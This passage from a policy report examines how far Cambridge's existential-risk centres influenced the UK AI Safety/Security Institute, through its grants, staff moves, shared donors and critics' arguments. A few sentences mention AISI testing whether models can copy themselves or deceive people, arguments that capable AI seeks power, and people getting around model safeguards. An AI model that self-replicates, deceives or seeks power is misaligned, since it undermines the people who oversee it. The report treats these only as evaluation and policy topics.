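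*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* matches AISI's programme less closely than its fame might suggest. Brundage and colleagues left out indirect harms, such as mass unemployment, and unintended dangers, such as rival developers cutting corners on safety, which they called urgent but outside the report's scope. AISI's programme covered some of these omitted areas, including changes in the labour market and the unplanned effects of interacting agents. The epistemic security work is a closer precedent, as is the 2023 briefing, which has a separate stage for the long-term spread of AI through society.

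AISI warned applicants that it might use "partial randomisation" when drawing up the shortlist, which is very nearly what Avin had proposed in his doctoral thesis. This is the most specific match between the grants and his work, but it doesn't prove that the idea came from him, because the British Academy had been awarding some small grants partly by lottery since 2022. In its account of how it chose the winners, AISI mentions reviewers and a panel but no lottery.

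When the government appointed Avin, it credited him with "a wealth of knowledge and experience" but named none of his papers. By the grades used here, the remaining evidence is textual matches and an overlap of people. The overlap is strong because Avin was leading the programme and could put his ideas into practice. It would be surprising if he had no effect on what AISI asked for. But Summerfield shared the leadership, the government announced the budget and the subject on the same day as Avin's appointment, and safety engineers had been studying whole systems for decades. Avin probably helped to shape the programme, but nothing public shows that CSER's research was the reason it existed.

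### After the change of name

When the government renamed AISI, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw this as a retreat from the public's concerns. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change excluded bias, discrimination and broader societal harms from AISI's scope, and that people affected by AI lost a way to challenge how it is governed.

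The criticism is fair on bias but too sweeping on societal harms. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* introduced "societal resilience", a new research activity that is largely the same as systemic AI safety. Its subjects included over-reliance on AI, unstable markets caused by interacting agents, threats to jobs and the economy, and risks to infrastructure with AI built into it.

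The grants had paid outsiders to explore the field, while the new team planned to do its own research, measuring the spread of AI by combining data on its use with interviews and field observation. In March 2026 AISI published an analysis of 177,000 tools made for AI agents, to find out what tasks agents were carrying out. A job advert that May called the team Societal Impacts, though AISI's June description of its work still listed societal resilience among its research areas.

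Most of the later grant money has gone to other schemes. AISI's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project for research on AI security, including cyberattacks and ways around a model's safeguards. A much larger scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that the project awarded £27 million to 60 teams in eight countries. That is almost seven times the first phase of the systemic safety grants, although not all of the money came from the British government. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the project's backers.

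The larger second-phase grants for systemic safety were still only planned in March 2026, according to Cummings. A month earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

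## Other moves, and the dispute over the network's influence

Only Whittlestone and Avin clearly went from a staff job at CSER or CFI to a post in UK AI policy. The table also includes three people with less direct links and two who moved in other directions.

| Person | Cambridge role | Destination | Date | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior research fellow, CFI; also worked at CSER | Head of AI Policy, CLTR | March 2022 | Staff; left Cambridge |
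| Shahar Avin | Senior research associate, CSER | Joint lead of the systemic safety grants, AISI | Announced May 2024 | Staff; secondment |
| Elizabeth Seger | Research assistant, CFI; led a CSER project; later an affiliate | Demos, then the Tony Blair Institute | At Demos by February 2024 | Borderline; junior post, with a job at GovAI in between |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor; CSER affiliate | Frontier AI Taskforce, later AISI | 2023 to early 2024 | Affiliate only |
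| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral student in machine learning | Adviser to the technology secretary | About 2022 to August 2024 | Student only |
| Haydn Belfield | Research associate and project manager, CSER | CSER, after working in Parliament | January 2017 | Opposite direction |
| Henry Shevlin | Associate director, CFI | Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Industry; still part-time at CFI |

The table is a minimum count of these moves. In January 2025 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed 29 alumni on its website, with their old job titles but not their present employers. Many of them would have had little reason to look for a job in AI policy, since AI is only one of CSER's subjects.

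### Seger, Krueger and Rajkumar

Seger comes closest to being a third mover. She was a research assistant at CFI during her Cambridge doctorate and led CSER's epistemic security project in 2020, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Seger*. She then went to GovAI rather than straight to a think tank. By February 2024 she was running the digital policy research hub at the think tank Demos, according to the Carnegie Council's *Elizabeth Seger*. She now works on global AI governance at the Tony Blair Institute and is still an AI:FAR affiliate. She has kept an interest from Cambridge, as her OECD profile lists epistemic security among her favourite research topics (OECD's *Elizabeth Seger*).

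Krueger helped to set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, when he was an assistant professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a research affiliate of CSER (CSER, *David Krueger*). In a February 2024 progress report, the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, thanked him for "a brilliant six months" as he returned to academia and advocacy (Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*). He has since moved to the University of Montreal. Crediting CSER with his appointment to the Taskforce would overstate the centre's influence, because Cambridge employed him to work on machine learning and many of his affiliations were elsewhere, including one at Berkeley.

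Rajkumar probably did more than anyone else in the table to create AISI. As senior policy adviser to the technology secretary, he co-founded the institute, helped create the Bletchley summit and worked on the UK's supercomputing programme, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. When Rajkumar left the civil service after two years, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make AISI happen, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*.

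His Cambridge link is a doctorate supervised by Krueger and Ferenc Huszár, with a scholarship funded by Twitter, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. No public source lists him as working at CSER or CFI, but he was familiar with their research, having written a paper on the harms of AI agents with Krueger and John Burden, who has worked at both centres. He was also recruiting for the Taskforce with Hogarth in July 2023, around the time one of his supervisors joined. No public record shows whether he was involved in that appointment. The government therefore had a Cambridge connection in 2023, but mainly through a machine-learning laboratory.

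### Traffic in other directions

Before Belfield joined CSER in January 2017, he was senior parliamentary researcher to a Labour MP in the shadow cabinet, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*. While at Cambridge he advised the British government, among others, and he later went to Google DeepMind. Some of the centres' access to politicians may therefore have come from hiring someone who already understood Parliament, rather than from research persuading politicians.

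Google DeepMind hired Shevlin as a "Philosopher" to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. He kept a part-time teaching and research job at CFI. His move has little to do with UK policy.

Several people at CLTR have had formal links to CSER without changing jobs. CSER's January 2025 list of research affiliates included CLTR's co-founder, Sophie Dannreuther, and its James Ginns. It didn't include Angus Mercer, although CLTR describes him as an affiliate too. These links matter for judging influence because when CSER and CLTR recommend the same policy to a minister, they don't count as two independent recommendations.

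Shared authorship may matter more than any of the affiliations. Jade Leung, who became the prime minister's adviser on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer, had helped to write *Future Proof* with Whittlestone, Belfield and CLTR's founders, according to CSER. She also wrote a proposal for international AI governance with Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Luke Kemp, then a CSER researcher. A count of job moves alone would leave her out. Few people were better placed to take a particular policy from those papers into government, but nobody has shown that she did, so this report still grades the link as an overlap of people.

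### The people who have run AISI

AISI's senior staff came mostly from AI companies, Oxford and the civil service. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as a research director and became chief scientist, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he led a team on aligning advanced AI. AISI appointed Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as a research director in January 2024, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). He had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up.

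Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, before he became interim director in 2025. His Cambridge link is a policy fellowship at the Centre for Science and Policy, which he began that August, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. That centre is separate from CSER and CFI, so it would be wrong to count him as part of their network. Nate Burnikell worked in the civil service on Covid-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees before he became the Taskforce's head of safety, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

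AISI's leadership changed in 2026. In August Oliver Ilott, its founding director, became head of the AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser, became AISI's director that month, Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Burnikell became chief strategy officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also described DSIT as "now scrapped", although AISI's website still listed the institute as part of DSIT in November.

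Leung stepped back from her two full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit research organisation in California, though he planned to keep advising AISI. By 30 November de Zoete and Burnikell were writing to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as AISI's directors.

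None of these people's published biographies includes a job at CSER or CFI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) draws its staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and puts its own funding at £66 million a year. One secondee from CSER is a very small part of an institute that size. Early on, though, a single academic could have had much more say in what AISI did, because it had only 23 technical researchers in February 2024.

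### The case against the network

The main criticism is that a small group of people with shared beliefs and donors persuaded the government to worry about extreme risks from future AI while it neglected the harm AI was already doing. Laurie Clarke made a version of this case in Politico in September 2023, in *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The following month The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, published an investigation of the Taskforce in Byline Times, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

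Much of the investigation concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have paid for a large share of the research on existential risk. The Citizens reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective-altruist bodies, but did not say how much was for research. He had also helped Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, the movement's best-known funder. Paul Christiano, a member of the Taskforce's advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

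The Citizens also looked at commercial interests. Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Commercial interests raise a different problem from donors' interests, because a donor who fears human extinction and an investor who wants DeepMind to prosper may both prefer to talk about future AI but don't necessarily want the same laws. The investigation establishes potential conflicts of interest, which the government should have explained more fully, but it doesn't trace any decision to them. Of the four people it examines in detail, only Krueger had a formal tie to CSER, and the article doesn't mention that tie.

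The more searching criticism came from inside CSER. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer argued that existing ways of studying existential risk weren't fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of future value. Under that definition, a civilisation that survived but never fulfilled its potential could count as a catastrophe. The definition depends on the beliefs that total well-being is what matters, that technology should transform humanity, and that the distant future deserves great weight.

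Most people don't hold those beliefs. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp (reprinted in 2024), calls the approach undemocratic because it speaks for all humanity while suiting the interests of elites who contribute to the risks. If they are right, a government that takes advice from this field may adopt the field's values without noticing. But the paper is about how academics define and study risk. It first came out before the Taskforce existed and offers no direct evidence about British ministers.

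A newer objection concerns the strength of the arguments for existential risk from AI. One of the two main arguments is that capable systems will tend to seek power, whatever their goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of this argument and cites Sunak's summit as an example of policy interest that needs a correspondingly strong case. The objection bears on part of AISI's work, such as its tests of whether models can copy themselves or deceive people. It has much less force against the tests for cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, where the danger comes from a person who wants to do harm.

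The AI Now Institute, an American research group that criticises corporate power over AI, makes the more practical complaint that existential concerns have often eclipsed the material harms of corporate control in policy fights and diverted attention from enforcing existing laws. A regulator can act on a discriminatory hiring tool, for example, without a theory of superintelligence. The complaint is hard to test because nobody knows whether ministers who ignored extreme risks would have spent the time on discrimination instead.

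### The shared donors

CSER and CLTR share a donor, Jaan Tallinn. He co-founded CSER, helped pay for its early work, and has also supported CLTR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making scheme that he largely finances. Belfield was the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism before he worked at CSER. So the critics are right that the two organisations draw on some of the same money and people.

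Some of the money came from other funders. CSER has had a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and the Leverhulme Trust paid to set up CFI, where Whittlestone first worked.

A shared donor is weak evidence that anyone dictated a policy, since donors tend to choose researchers who already agree with them. Money can still affect what people feel free to write. Before publishing *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argued with colleagues about whether effective-altruist funders might refuse to support them and their institutions. But the paper did come out, and two CSER researchers, SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, later included it in an anthology they edited, which suggests that the centre was not trying to suppress dissent.

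### The replies

In 2023, Whittlestone told TIME that she was "somewhat skeptical" of AI companies that keep promising large social benefits if they can just push ahead. She wanted the Bletchley summit to go beyond voluntary commitments, which she called "pinky promises", and had encouraged officials to include experts in AI ethics. These positions count against the charge that she was helping companies to distract the public.

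She also rejected the choice between present and future harms. She had co-written a paper arguing that the distinction between near-term and long-term risks was unhelpful, and she thought more oversight of technology companies would help with both, though she admitted that the two sometimes compete. She partly agreed with the critics. She thought extreme risks were getting so much attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far", while inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting too little in UK policy.

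Her case for independence from AI companies is strong, since CLTR isn't one and she could criticise them in public. But that doesn't make CLTR independent of philanthropic donors, and the critics were worried about both.

The centres can also point to their research on present harms. LCFI says AI:FAR studies both the near-term and long-term effects of AI, and AI:FAR shares its project on global politics with a separate programme on narratives and justice. Seger and Avin's work on epistemic security dealt with propaganda and public trust, which were problems long before advanced AI. This research doesn't show that the centres gave present harms equal weight, and CSER's name reflects the priority it gives to existential risk.

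Irving defends AISI by arguing that it has to work on dangers at very different stages. Some, such as people getting around a model's safeguards, are already here, and researchers can test the defences directly. He acknowledges "wide disagreement" about how plausible it is that people will lose control of AI systems, but he thinks a government should work on both dangers. That is reasonable, though most of the dispute is about how to divide the money, which his argument doesn't settle.

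### The timing of the turn to extreme risks

Neither of the two clear movers had a government job in 2023, when the government's interest in extreme risks grew fastest. Avin was still at CSER when ministers created the Taskforce, held the summit and launched AISI. When he later joined the government, he worked on the systemic safety grants, which were close to what the critics had wanted. Whittlestone was at CLTR and advising officials, so she could have had some influence from outside government.

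A critic could answer that influence doesn't require a government post, and that Krueger, Rajkumar, Christiano and Leung were all in or around the new institution. This is a fair description of a network, but one much wider than the two Cambridge centres, with its strongest links in AI companies, Oxford and North America. The jobs in the table give little support to the idea that CSER or CFI placed people in government who then changed its priorities.

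Politicians were also hearing about the danger from others. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The Tony Blair Institute urged ministers to make the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Sunak also had reasons of his own. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government noted criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus", but thought the prime minister deserved credit for trying to lead on a subject that mattered to Britain (*Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*).

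Later events count against the view that the network controlled policy. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a "sharp turn" in Britain's approach after its early leadership on AI safety. The government did not introduce the binding rules that Whittlestone and her co-authors had proposed, and AISI moved closer to the intelligence agencies.

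The critics have a better case on what AISI neglected. In October 2023 the Taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, as a research director, but by February she and Hogarth had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating". Summerfield took over research on societal impacts, so work on the subject continued. A year later the government removed bias from AISI's remit. By then ministers were presenting AISI as a national security body, and the decision reflected their priorities more than anything Cambridge had recommended.

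By October 2026 the debate was more about whether AISI, which had no regulatory powers, was enough than about who had founded it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but described its path as "delicate" as calls for regulation grew.
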